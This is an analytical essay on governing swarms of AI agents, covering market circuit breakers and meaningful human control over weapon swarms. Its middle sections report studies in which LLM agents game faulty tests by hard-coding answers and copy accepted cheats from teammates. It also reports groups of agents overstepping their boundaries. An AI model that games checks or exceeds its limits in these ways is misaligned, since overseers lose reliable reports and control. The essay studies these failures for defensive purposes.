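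Some group effects come from how agents interact rather than from the sum of their individual actions. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, describes an experiment in which LLM agents earned a reward for choosing the same name as a partner. The group could develop a strong preference for one name even when no agent showed that preference individually. If the shop's stock agents came to favour one supplier in this way, the owner could inspect all 60 and find nothing wrong, because the preference would show only in a record of the group's orders.

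### How one accepted cheat spreads

Agents that can see one another's work may also stop keeping to their limits, in which case the third premise would not hold. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this through reward hacking, which means passing a check by exploiting a flaw in it. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked.

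Each agent received a programming problem with a set of visible tests, including a faulty one that every correct program would fail. For example, a test might expect a program that adds numbers to answer 5 when given 2 and 2. Agents were told not to alter the tests or write special cases for them, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An honest agent could stop and explain, or submit correct code that failed the faulty test. In the addition example, an agent could cheat by writing a program that answers 5 when given 2 and 2 but otherwise adds correctly.

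Agents in teams could also open a shared record of the code that teammates had submitted in the previous round. The record labelled code that passed the visible tests as accepted and other code as rejected. In the first round it was empty, yet agents in teams cheated far more often than agents working alone. Vaid found that a single sentence in the teams' instructions caused the difference. It told agents that the system would accept any program that passed the visible tests:

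| | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 4 of 60 cheated (7%) | 30 of 68 (44%) |
| In a team, with an empty record | 4 of 68 (6%) | 133 of 408 (33%) |

The figures come from three experiments with the same OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Agents learned from the sentence what the system would reward, and many acted on that, even though the sentence did not permit cheating and every agent's instructions still banned it.

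Once a teammate's cheat appeared in the record as accepted, 94 per cent of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. The gap probably exaggerates the effect, because Vaid did not choose which teams saw a cheat, and a problem that made one agent likely to cheat probably made its teammates likely to cheat too. In a later experiment that controlled what the record contained, one accepted cheat raised the same model's cheating rate from 44 to 96 per cent. The rate for GPT-4.1 rose from 9 to 86 per cent, while GPT-5.6 Terra's rose less, from 17 to 58 per cent.

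Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so this ranking may not hold elsewhere.

### Why rejection came too late

Rejecting a cheat reduced copying but did not stop it. In one experiment, agents saw a record stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance of a teammate's cheat and that the teammate had received a penalty. Copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record (34 per cent) still cheated.

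Vaid offers two explanations. The first is that agents treat an accepted cheat as permission, and some cited the acceptance in their written reasoning. The second is that the record shows agents how to cheat, because it includes code that passes a test no correct program can pass. Rejecting a cheat withdraws the permission, but agents can still see the method. Removing rejected cheats from the record might therefore work better than labelling them, but Vaid did not test this.

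Cheating also spread without any labels. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. On one problem, the overall cheating rate rose from 11 to 30 per cent in three rounds. On a second problem, cheating did not spread, and none of 3,055 submissions broke the rule.

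Warnings from honest agents helped most when they came early. In the networks, they held cheating to 12 per cent instead of 30. In a smaller experiment, 20 per cent of agents cheated after a warning when the record had no labels, compared with 82 per cent when the record already labelled the cheat as accepted.

All the tasks were programming problems in which honest work could not pass the checks, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Agents may behave better when the honest route can succeed, but faulty checks are common enough in ordinary work. A low rate of cheating among single agents also gives little reassurance about a team. If each of 16 agents has an independent 7 per cent chance of cheating, there is a 69 per cent chance that at least one will (1 − 0.93¹⁶ ≈ 0.69). One cheating agent is enough to start the spread if the system accepts its work and shows it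 to the others.

### Deciding what to accept

People who supervise swarms set rules through the test for accepting work as much as through written bans. Suppose a shop forbids its customer-service agents to close a complaint before the customer is satisfied, but a program counts every closed complaint as a success. An agent that closes complaints early still gets a good score, which in effect approves the practice, and the other agents can read its cases in the shared log.

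Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes tests the agents cannot see. The shop could wait for the customer's own answer before recording a success. Agents should also be able to report a faulty check before the system accepts anything that exploits it, and someone has to read those reports. Admitting that the test was faulty cut copying from 86 to 44 per cent for GPT-4.1, but only from 95 to 81 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna.

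Owners should also test agents under the conditions in which they will work. GPT-5.6 Luna looked fairly trustworthy alone, and only a test that showed it other agents' graded work revealed the problem. Handing the work to a new agent after a cheat may help. Within the same conversation, agents cheated on a new problem 70 per cent of the time after seeing an accepted cheat, compared with 32 per cent after seeing an empty record. When a new agent took over with only written notes, the rates were 39 and 32 per cent.

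### Unruly swarms

*When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026) uses the example of 100 fishing boats to discuss alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. The boats hear a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, while ten carry on and return with a full catch. Fewer captains may turn back next time, because the boats that ignored the warning caught more fish.

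They use the term "unruly swarms" for groups of agents whose interactions produce behaviour that people could not predict even if they aligned each agent separately. They expect such groups because aligned agents do not necessarily make an aligned group, and because any real environment will also contain unaligned agents. The boat example illustrates only the second reason, since ten captains were willing to ignore the warning from the start.

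The price cuts illustrate the first better, although an agent can obey a limit without being aligned. An agent that shared all the owner's aims would want to know what the other 29 were doing before it cut the price. Without that information, it could still contribute to the loss despite its good aims.

Experiments with language models suggest the same. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) compared groups and single agents on consultancy and software tasks. The groups met business goals better but scored lower on ethics. In the groups, one agent made a proposal and others with different specialisms improved on it. Single agents refused more often and produced less harmful work. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, reviews this and similar studies and cautions that none of them shows that the individual agents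 were perfectly aligned initially. The studies are still evidence that today's safety training does not carry over reliably to groups, which is what matters to anyone deploying groups now.

The danger also exists outside experiments. *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students* (Morris, 2026) reports that groups of agents at OpenAI acted outside the boundaries set for them over a period of days in July 2026.

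Bariach and Law still consider training safe agents essential, but they want people to invest as seriously in the conditions and incentives under which agents interact. In their harbour example, a ban on selling fish caught after a warning would remove the reward for ignoring the warning, whatever the captains' values. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) gives an example from prediction markets, where participants bet on future events. If agents copy the early bets, the operator could delay showing the totals so that each agent has to form its own estimate.

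### Who enforces the rules between owners

The strongest objection to relying on the environment is that a ban on selling the fish needs someone to enforce it. The shop's owner can change the conditions for all 300 of its agents, but not for its suppliers' or competitors' agents. Baronchelli expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them. Großmann adds that alignment has to be established again at each level, so a well-behaved group can still do harm when it meets other groups.

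Some harms between owners do not need a common enforcer. Baronchelli recalls two booksellers on Amazon whose pricing programs tracked each other in 2011, until one biology book was listed at more than $23 million. If one program always charges 1 per cent less than its rival and the other always charges 30 per cent more, prices rise by about 29 per cent each time both respond. A £50 book then passes £1 million after 40 rounds. Either seller could have stopped the rise alone by setting a maximum price. Whaling is different, because a captain who turns back alone loses the catch and may save no whales.

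Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by who can act. One organisation may govern all the agents, several organisations may agree on shared rules, or agents may meet in an open environment with no central authority. Each setting gives an organisation less control than the one before, and nobody currently has the power to deal with some of the risks.

Hyland-Wood and colleagues propose a technical safeguard for organisations that have agreed on rules but do not trust one another. In their simulated town, an action took effect only if every organisation other than the agent's own had checked and approved it. One dishonest organisation approved its own agent's crimes 79 times, but the other two organisations refused each one. A central system run by an honest organisation prevented crime equally well, so the extra checks are worth having only where trust is lacking.

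This removes the need for a trusted enforcer, but people must still agree on what to forbid. The checks also cannot detect whether a permitted message is misleading. They work only on agents that have to act through the shared system, so fishing boats that can sell their catch in another harbour would escape them.

In reply, Baronchelli proposes dividing the powers among several institutions, as markets do, and asking whether a person harmed by the combined actions of many agents can reach someone with the authority to put it right. Shared airspace for drones already works somewhat like this, but it depends on the regulator controlling something every operator needs.

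Agents that buy and sell online have no single equivalent of airspace. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) warn that markets of such agents are on course to emerge spontaneously and be closely tied to the human economy, and propose designing them deliberately instead. Until someone does, the shop can require a supplier's agents to record every offer in a log that both businesses keep, and refuse to deal with agents that don't. It can't control what those agents arrange with its competitors.

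## When to step in: halts, delays and the example of stock markets

The fifth premise of the argument for indirect control is that people notice failures and can act in time. How much time they have depends on how fast the harm grows. But intervening as early as possible isn't always best, because an instruction that reaches a swarm too soon can make things worse.

### Four delays

Someone has to notice that something is wrong, understand it, decide what to do, and then wait for the decision to take effect:

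response time = noticing + understanding + deciding + taking effect

Suppose a faulty update makes the customer-service agents in the imaginary shop send a £20 voucher to everyone who writes in. They send 40 a minute, which costs the shop £800 a minute. The owner notices after six minutes, takes four more to find the cause and two to decide what to do, and the fix takes three to reach every agent. By then, 15 minutes have passed and the shop has lost £12,000.

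If the shop can afford to lose £4,000, the owner has five minutes to respond, but takes longer than that just to notice the problem. An alarm that went off after 30 seconds would cut the response time to nine and a half minutes and the loss to £7,600, which is still too much. A cap of ten vouchers a minute would reduce the loss to £3,000 even if the owner were no faster. Limits therefore both prevent harm and give people time to deal with the harm that gets through.

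Stepping in quickly matters even more when harm compounds. If customers tell their friends and the number of vouchers doubles every three minutes, the agents will be sending less than six times as many after seven and a half minutes, but 32 times as many after 15.

Seeing an alarm is only part of noticing a problem. Hussein and Abbass describe a widely used model in which a supervisor has to perceive the facts, combine them into a picture of the situation and predict what will happen next. Interruptions slow this down. According to *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming*, people can need up to seven seconds just to return to a task after an interruption.

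*Robust Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms* (Sycara, 2016) reports two experiments on directing a supervisor's attention. Operators searched for disaster victims through robots' cameras while also repairing robots that failed. When all the failures were alike, operators made repairs faster with a panel of alarms than with no help, and the alarms also did better than a queue that chose the next robot for them. When some repairs took longer than others, a queue that put the quickest repairs first resolved failures about as well as the alarms, and operators using it missed fewer victims. Alarms therefore help supervisors notice failures, but supervisors may need more help when several things go wrong at once.

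### How people choose the moment

*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) models a supervisor as someone who adds up a robot's errors and steps in once the total passes a threshold. More tolerant supervisors have a higher threshold, and experience seems to raise it. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), Jiang, Sikka and colleagues showed 27 people recordings of a simulated robot exploring four tunnels. In each tunnel the robot eventually got stuck, and participants could help it once by marking a point for it to drive to. Novices stepped in significantly earlier than people with more experience.

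The statistics treat each person's four runs as if they came from four different people, so the difference is less certain than it looks. The experienced group's patience is also better suited to supervising a robot that wastes a minute in a tunnel than a program that loses £800 in the same time.

Stepping in doesn't always help. *Q-OIL* (2026) recorded eight people correcting a simulated robot arm while it learned three tasks. They tended to take over when the robot stalled, and their action was better than the robot's in only 52 to 70 per cent of corrections. They were familiar with controlling robots and were watching only one.

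### Why waiting can help

Operators have another reason to wait when they oversee a group of robots. Each robot adjusts to its neighbours, so the group needs time to settle after an instruction, and a second instruction may arrive while the robots are still scattered. Researchers call the benefit of leaving a swarm alone for a while "neglect benevolence". This is roughly the opposite of the assumption behind fan-out, that a robot's performance only gets worse while nobody attends to it.

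Even a single robot can show the effect. Suppose a robot covers half the remaining distance to its target every ten seconds, so it slows as it approaches. It sets off for a target 100 metres away, but its supervisor now wants it at 60 metres.

| New instruction arrives after | Robot's position then | Robot is within a metre of its new target after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 0 m | 59 seconds |
| 13 seconds | 59 m | 13 seconds |
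| 30 seconds | 87.5 m | 78 seconds |

The robot is still moving fast at 59 metres if it follows the old target, but it slows down much earlier if it follows the new one. The best plan is to keep the old target for most of the way and then switch. Switching too late is worse than switching immediately, because the robot has to come back.

Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, defined this formally. Their definition requires a description of how the swarm moves, a human input, a goal and a measure of success, such as the time to reach the goal. The swarm shows neglect benevolence if, in at least one state, giving the input immediately leads to a worse result than giving it later. They proved that a class of linear systems has such states, and devised an algorithm that calculates the best moment to give the input. Because a single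 such state is enough to meet the definition, the proof doesn't mean that waiting usually helps.

In one of Sycara's examples, when a swarm received a new goal immediately, it split up and only four robots reached the goal. When the instruction came later, all of them did. In another example, robots had to change formation. An instruction after 10.0 seconds was too early, and the best time was 20.6 seconds. Some deadlines could be met only if the instruction was delayed. Thome has applied this timing calculation to small physical robots.

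### Whether people learn to wait

The idea came from an experiment on communication delays. In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) asked 21 people to steer 40 simulated robots around a field with 40 hidden targets. A target counted as found only when at least six robots detected it together. Each robot received every new heading with a random error, then corrected it by averaging its heading with its neighbours' every two seconds. A new command therefore brought the errors back just as the robots' headings were starting to align.

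Each person did the task with no delay, with a delay of ten seconds in each direction, and with the same delay plus a display that predicted where the robots would be.

| | No delay | Delay | Delay with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands per person | 27.8 | 17.8 | 18.9 |
| How well connected the swarm was | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |
| Targets found | 19.9 | 16.7 | 18.9 |

The delay made people wait to see what each command had done, which helped the swarm hold together. Walker and colleagues take this as support for neglect benevolence. But people found the most targets when they had no delay and gave the most commands, so the experiment shows that frequent commands break up a swarm, not that they worsen the overall result. The finding about the prediction is more useful for a supervisor, because with the prediction people gave about a third fewer commands than they did without a delay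 and found nearly as many targets.

Later experiments tested timing directly. In *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing* (2015), Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues had people choose when to switch a swarm from one formation to another. Participants learned to switch close to the best moment, especially when the display showed how far the robots had come towards agreement. But according to Li, Nam and colleagues in *Human Interaction Through an Optimal Sequencer to Control Robotic Swarms*, people almost always switched too early.

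Software could instead calculate when to step in, but people may not use it. Li and colleagues gave 11 of 21 participants a program that chose manoeuvres for a swarm of ten robots after the participant had set how long each manoeuvre should last. These participants used the program for only a quarter of their plans, and their routes were not significantly shorter than those of the group without it. The program took up to eight seconds to answer and sometimes steered the robots towards an obstacle, which probably contributed to these results.

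Waiting helps only if the group is settling down and does little harm in the meantime. The shop's vouchers meet neither condition, so the owner should stop them at once and find the cause afterwards. If 40 code agents are halfway through reorganising the checkout, though, a new design may leave half the code following the old plan and half the new. Letting them finish their current stage could be quicker, but no equation describes how LLM agents settle, so the owner would have to judge from experience when to step in.

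### Five seconds on 6 May 2010

US financial markets probably offer the longest record of people governing fast automated agents indirectly, without approving each trade. Brokers control which orders reach an exchange, exchanges limit how far and how fast prices may move, and officials can cancel trades afterwards. These controls correspond to access rules, boundary conditions and arbitration, and most took their present form after something went wrong.

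The best-documented failure happened on May 6, 2010, and lasted less than half an hour. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a report by the staffs of two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, describes how investors were already worried about Greek debt that day. At 2:32 p.m., an investment company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The price of an E-Mini follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, so selling the contracts protects an investor against falling share prices.

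The program's only limit was that it aimed to sell 9 per cent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or speed. This works while heavy trading means many willing buyers. But the first buyers were largely high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within moments and avoid holding much. They soon sold the contracts on, often to one another, and these sales also counted as trading. If programs passing contracts back and forth raise trading from 10,000 contracts a minute to 50,000, 9 per cent rises from 900 to 4,500, although nobody new wants to buy.

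The price fell about 3 per cent in the four minutes from 2:41. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders exchanged over 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than before. Offers to buy shrank to less than 1 per cent of that morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7 per cent in 15 seconds. The last part of the fall was faster still, with a drop of 12.75 points in about half a second, according to Duffy (2010), chairman of CME Group, which runs the exchange.

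At 2:45:28 the exchange's software automatically stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise. The pause worked even though no one had found or removed the cause, and the selling program kept running until about 2:51 while prices climbed.

During those five seconds, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, as the Institute for Financial Markets (2011) explains, but the exchange did not carry any out. This gave buyers a chance to return before the next trade set a new price. CME Group points out that the E-Mini stopped falling at the pause, while the stock market, which had no equivalent pause, continued its steep decline. CME had an interest in praising its own safeguard, and one recovery can't show what would have happened without the pause, but the timing supports its account.

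*The Flash Crash*, a study of the exchange's trading records, found that the high-frequency programs traded on 6 May much as they had on the three days before, and concluded that they did not cause the crash. None of them had to malfunction for it to happen. As with the shop's 30 small price cuts, ordinary behaviour added up to a result no participant wanted.

### When everyone stops separately

Many individual firms in the stock market had set their trading systems to pause automatically if prices moved too far, and many of these pauses took effect that afternoon. They gave staff time to check what was happening, but there was a lot to check, including whether the firm's data was wrong and whether there had been a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Some firms resumed trading by hand but could follow only a few shares, and a significant number left the market.

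Each pause was sensible for the firm that made it, but together the pauses removed the buyers. Firms obliged to quote prices continuously could do so with "stub quotes", prices so extreme that nobody was supposed to accept them. When no other quotes were left, automatic orders to sell at any price went through at a penny a share, and some orders to buy at $100,000.

By about 3 p.m. most prices were back to normal. After the market closed, the exchanges and the industry's own regulator agreed to cancel every trade made at least 60 per cent above or below the 2:40 price. That covered over 20,000 trades in more than 300 shares and funds. For a share priced at $40 at 2:40, they cancelled sales at $16 but let sales at $17 stand.

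A single threshold let officials make 20,000 rulings in one evening, but traders had not known in advance where it would be. The staff report lists this uncertainty among the reasons firms hesitated to trade. A firm that bought a falling share and sold it again could end up owing shares if officials cancelled only the purchase. Unclear arbitration can therefore worsen an emergency by making participants hesitate to trade.

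Regulators responded quickly. From June 2010, exchanges paused trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved at least 10 per cent within five minutes, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC bans stub quotes blamed for flash-crash losses*. Regulators also barred market makers, the firms that quote prices continuously, from quoting prices far from the market price. CME Group (2010) called for the same price limits and brief pauses across all share markets, so that a halt in one would not move the trouble to another.

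### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In November 2010 the SEC also adopted the market access rule. Before then, some brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name, and the broker didn't check them first. The rule requires a broker to have controls that reject an order before it reaches the market if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or if its price or size looks like a mistake. The broker, not the customer, must control these checks.

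Knight Capital, one of the largest US share traders, lacked such a check when its trading system malfunctioned on 1 August 2012. According to the SEC's later order against the company, a technician had failed to install new software on one of eight servers. The new software reused a switch that had once turned on an old function, and the eighth server still had that function. It was meant to keep sending small orders until a customer's full order was complete, but years earlier Knight had moved the part that counted completed shares, so the function could no longer detect when to stop.

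In about 45 minutes after the market opened at 9:30, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight lost over $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute.

From about 8 a.m., an hour and a half before any harm, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with the old function. The company had not designed these as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, staff looked for the fault while the system was still running. They guessed that the new software was to blame and removed it from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old function on those too. This made the problem worse, as did every minute they spent looking for the fault while trading continued. Stopping all orders first would have let them investigate without adding to the harm.

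A working access check could have blocked Knight's orders without anyone having to diagnose the fault. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to any system that could block an order, and the position grew to billions of dollars. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the market access rule. Arbitration didn't help much either, because the exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks. Prices of the other stocks had not moved far enough from their usual levels, although the total cost of the trades in them nearly destroyed the company.

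### Too many halts on 24 August 2015

By 2015, moving price bands had replaced the original trading halts for individual shares. An exchange may not carry out a trade outside the band, and trading stops for five minutes if the price stays at its edge. On 24 August that year, after steep falls in China, US shares dropped sharply at the opening. SEC staff later counted 1,278 five-minute halts that day in 471 shares and funds, mostly early in the morning.

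Many of the halts affected exchange-traded funds, which hold a collection of shares but trade like a single one. Market makers price such a fund by adding up the values of the shares in it. When some of those shares have not opened or have stopped trading, market makers no longer know what the fund is worth, and they can't protect themselves by trading the shares. They offer less for the fund or withdraw, so its price falls until it hits the band and trading in the fund stops too. The prices of some funds fell far below the value of the shares they held.

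The bands also slowed the recovery, because a price returning to normal could hit the upper edge and trigger another halt. The shop's limit on price changes would delay the correction of a typing error in the same way. Each rule applied to one security, but the securities depended on one another. A halt that protected one security could deprive traders of the information they needed to trade ten others.

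The exchanges afterwards changed how trading restarts. If buy and sell orders are still badly out of balance when a halt ends, the share's main exchange extends the halt and widens the range of prices at which trading can reopen. Other exchanges wait for its reopening price.

### The rules in 2026

These are the main protections for US shares during regular trading hours:

| Rule | Role | How it works |
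|---|---|---|
| Market access | Access | The broker checks each order before it reaches an exchange and rejects those that exceed a financial limit or look mistaken |
| Price bands | Limit | Trades in larger companies' shares above $3 must stay within 5 per cent of the average price over the last five minutes, and most others above $3 within 10 per cent. Cheaper shares have wider bands, and many bands double near the close |
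| Pause in one share | Limit | If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading stops for at least five minutes |
| Halt of the whole market | Limit | A fall in the S&P 500 of 7 per cent from the previous day's close stops trading for 15 minutes, as does a fall of 13 per cent. After 3:25 p.m. only a fall of 20 per cent stops it, which ends trading for the day at any hour |
| Clearly erroneous trades | Arbitration | An exchange can cancel trades at obviously wrong prices, mainly where the bands did not apply or failed |

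The market-wide halt came into use on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread.

The last row shows the change since 2010. The bands now prevent most of the trades that officials would once have cancelled, and a trade inside them normally stands. Traders know this beforehand, so they have less reason to withdraw. But the bands cannot detect a mistake like Knight's, because most of its trades were at reasonable prices and only the access check counts how much a firm has bought.

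### What carries over to LLM agents

A swarm of LLM agents can fail in the same ways. The agents can treat one another's activity as real demand, as the selling program did, and they can withdraw together. The shop's owner could borrow the market's two best remedies, an automatic pause that doesn't wait for a diagnosis and a running total that can block the next action.

Markets are easier to govern than agent swarms in four respects. First, trades pass through a limited number of regulated venues. The E-Mini traded on one exchange, which could halt trading for everyone at once. Shares trade on many venues, and regulators needed years of rule-making to coordinate halts across them. An LLM agent might send an email, edit a file and place an order through three unconnected companies.

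Markets also have a common measure of harm. A program can compare each price with the one a moment earlier without understanding why anyone is trading. It has no similar way to measure how wrong a reply to a customer is. The shop can measure some things this way, such as vouchers per minute, and should base its automatic halts on them, but those halts will miss failures that leave the numbers unchanged.

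Market participants are also identified. Duffy told the US Senate that more than 250 firms and 9,000 user accounts were active in the E-Mini during the hour of the crash, and investigators could reconstruct who had traded what. Each order has a broker with legal duties behind it. An agent that contacts the shop, by contrast, may have no known owner.

Finally, someone has the legal authority to stop trading and reverse trades. Reversing a trade is also unusually simple, because the shares go back to one side and the money to the other. The shop can cancel an unused voucher, but it can't undo a promise that a customer has already acted on.

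### Stopping halfway through a job

An exchange can stop between two trades because each trade is complete in itself, but a single step of agents' work often isn't. Suppose one agent takes a customer's payment for a coat, a second reserves the coat and a third sends it. If everything stops after the payment, the customer has paid for a coat that the shop may sell to somebody else.

Suppose 100 such orders are always in progress, each takes a minute, and for six seconds of that time the customer has paid but nothing is reserved. An instant stop would leave about ten orders in that gap, and repairing them at five minutes each would take somebody 50 minutes. Letting those orders reach the reservation would take at most six seconds. Even if the agents were also sending £800 of faulty vouchers a minute, the extra six seconds would cost only £80.

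The safe stopping points must be set for the whole job, not for each agent. If the reserving agent stops right after its own step, the paying agent's customers will wait for a reservation that never comes. The owner should first block new orders, then let the linked steps finish, and then stop everything else. This needs a time limit because a faulty agent might never finish. An agent controlled by an attacker should lose its access immediately, and an ordinary program can complete or undo its orders.

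During the stop, agents could still read data, correct their plans and cancel requests, as traders could in the five-second pause, but no payment or message would leave the shop. A drone needs a different kind of stop, because hovering drains its battery and it must have somewhere to land.

Agents also need to restart in a set order. If 300 agents each produce one action a minute, a ten-minute stop leaves up to 3,000 actions waiting, many based on outdated stock levels and prices. Releasing them all at once could cause another emergency. The shop should discard the old actions and restart the agents that count stock before the agents that set prices, so that the pricing agents have reliable counts to work from.

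## Whether setting limits counts as human control

A person can start, stop and restart a swarm properly without having decided what it did. Even if all five premises of the argument for indirect control hold, the argument leaves open whether people who only set limits have the control that law and ethics require, and who is responsible for the result. Most of the debate concerns weapons, but the owner of the imaginary shop faces the same questions whenever an agent makes a promise the owner never saw.

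### Tracking and tracing

The control that people ought to keep is usually called "meaningful human control". In the debate on weapons, the term means that people, not computers, remain in control of decisions about lethal force and morally responsible for them. Many governments and scholars endorsed the principle before anyone had a detailed theory of it. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to supply a theory that engineers and lawmakers could use.

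They first argue that being in the loop is not enough for human control, because someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on has no real basis for a decision. Causing the outcome on purpose is also not enough if the person is in no position to understand what the machine can do.

Their own answer adapts a theory of everyday responsibility by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza. On that theory, people control an action if it comes from a process of their own that responds to reasons. For example, a driver who would brake for a child is in control of the car even on a day when no child appears. The theory doesn't require choices to be free of outside causes, so handing part of the process to a machine doesn't automatically end anyone's responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions:

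- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- Tracing: it is always possible to trace an outcome back to at least one person in the chain of design and use. That person must have been able to understand what the system could do and that others might hold them responsible for it.

Neither condition requires anyone to approve each action, so a swarm under indirect control could meet both.

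### A radar beside a school

Suppose a commander sends 20 armed drones to destroy mobile radars. The drones may attack only radars, within an area of five by five kilometres, for 40 minutes, and no more than five times in all. Twelve minutes after launch, a radar truck pulls into the yard of a school where families are sheltering. A drone recognises the radar's signal and attacks, killing people in the school. The swarm has kept to every limit, but the commander did not foresee this attack.

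The swarm fails the tracking condition because the commander wanted to destroy radars and spare civilians, but the drones could respond only to the first reason. The limit on the area had substituted for responding to the second, because the area was empty when the commander chose it, but this no longer worked once the families arrived. A drone that broke off its attack on seeing people would have met the condition in this case, though perhaps not in others.

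The outcome can trace back to the commander even if the commander didn't foresee this truck and this school. A commander who knew that the drones find radars by their signals and cannot detect people also knew that they would attack a radar wherever it was parked, so the outcome traces back to the commander. But if the manufacturer had promised that the drones avoid civilians, and its engineers knew that this worked only in open country, the outcome traces back to the manufacturer. If nobody was in a position to know how the drones would behave in a town, the tracing condition fails too, even if many people signed the order.

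The commander in the first version was therefore not in control, but can still be to blame for launching a swarm that could not respond to an obvious reason to hold back.

It also matters whose reasons a swarm responds to. Verbruggen (2019), in *The Question of Swarms Control*, compares two US air-defence systems. Commanders write rules for the naval system Aegis before each mission, and a person must insert a physical key before a missile can fire. Operators of the Patriot system choose between modes that its makers programmed in advance. Some therefore argue that Aegis reflects the commander's intentions, while Patriot reflects those of its designers and testers. Verbruggen expects most operators to control swarms through "playbooks" of ready-made tactics. Such a swarm might respond well to human reasons, but these would be the reasons of people who have never seen the battlefield.

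The tracking condition must also apply to the group. When 30 pricing agents cut a coat's price below cost, each responded to the owner's wish to match a competitor, but the group did not respond to the owner's wish to avoid a loss.

### Limits on targets, area, duration and scale

Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, propose a practical way to keep control of such weapons. Their report was a joint project of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). They identify the core problem as the fact that the surroundings trigger the weapon. The person who activates it doesn't know exactly what it will attack, when or where. They recommend combining three kinds of control:

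- limits on the weapon, including its types of target, its task, its area, how long it operates and the effects it can have, plus a way to deactivate it
- control of the surroundings, for example by using the weapon only where there are no civilians, or by keeping civilians out while it operates
- supervision by a person who can step in where necessary

Together these must give the user reasonable certainty about the effects of an attack and the ability to limit them as the law requires. Weapons aimed at people may need further restrictions on ethical grounds. Article 36 (2025), a campaign group that helped introduce the idea of meaningful human control, also supports limits on an operation's target types, duration, area and scale.

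Swarms make that certainty harder to achieve. Verbruggen describes four ways to coordinate one. A leader can command every drone, or orders can pass down through several levels. Without a leader, the drones can vote or bid for tasks, or each can react to its neighbours. Central planning is easier to predict, but armies are interested in leaderless swarms because they can survive jamming and the loss of any one drone. *A Framework for Safely Scaling Multi-Agent Teams*, an article for the Australian Army, points out that people do not direct the communication within a resilient swarm, whose members take over from one another. A commander may therefore not know which drone will attack or why.

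Engineers can verify that each drone meets its specification, but Verbruggen notes that they cannot verify the group's behaviour by testing drones individually. Designers often add some randomness so that the drones don't all do the same thing at once, which makes errors harder to reproduce.

When Verbruggen wrote, most swarms existed only in simulations or laboratories, and she thought operational ones were decades away. The field exercise in which one commander directed more than a hundred robots took place only two years later. Better drones would still have the same difficulty, because it comes from the way they interact. If each drone joins any attack that a neighbour begins, one mistaken identification could use up all five permitted attacks in seconds, so a 40-minute limit would make no difference.

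### Are limits enough?

Boulanin and colleagues ask for supervision where it is necessary as well as limits. Someone who wants to use swarms beyond the reach of a radio link needs a stronger claim, that limits set before launch can be enough by themselves:

1. The law requires a person to judge each attack, and one attack can include many strikes.
2. With suitable limits, a person can predict the swarm's effects well enough to make that judgement before launch.
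3. The judgement remains valid until the swarm stops.
4. The swarm keeps to its limits.

Therefore a commander who sets suitable limits has exercised the control that the law requires.

Scholars disagree about when a human has to make the judgement. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Roorda, who argues that correct planning under NATO's targeting procedures preserves human control, and O'Connell and Asaro, who insist on a "near-time decision" to begin each attack. According to a transcript of UN talks on these weapons, Israel argued that once personnel have determined a specific target, a human has already made the critical judgement. That argument is persuasive for a drone sent to destroy a known radar at a known place, but less so for a swarm sent to find any radar in 25 square kilometres, because nobody has chosen a specific target. A defender could reply that artillery officers also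 fire without seeing every vehicle they will hit, but a shell, unlike such a swarm, can't search for another target if the first has left.

Even if nobody can predict how 20 interacting drones will behave, the second premise can still hold, because the commander has to judge only the worst outcome the limits allow. If an area contains only radars and sand, any five strikes within the limits are acceptable, whatever messages the drones exchange beforehand. In a town, however, the worst permitted outcome is five strikes on the school yard, which no commander could lawfully approve in advance.

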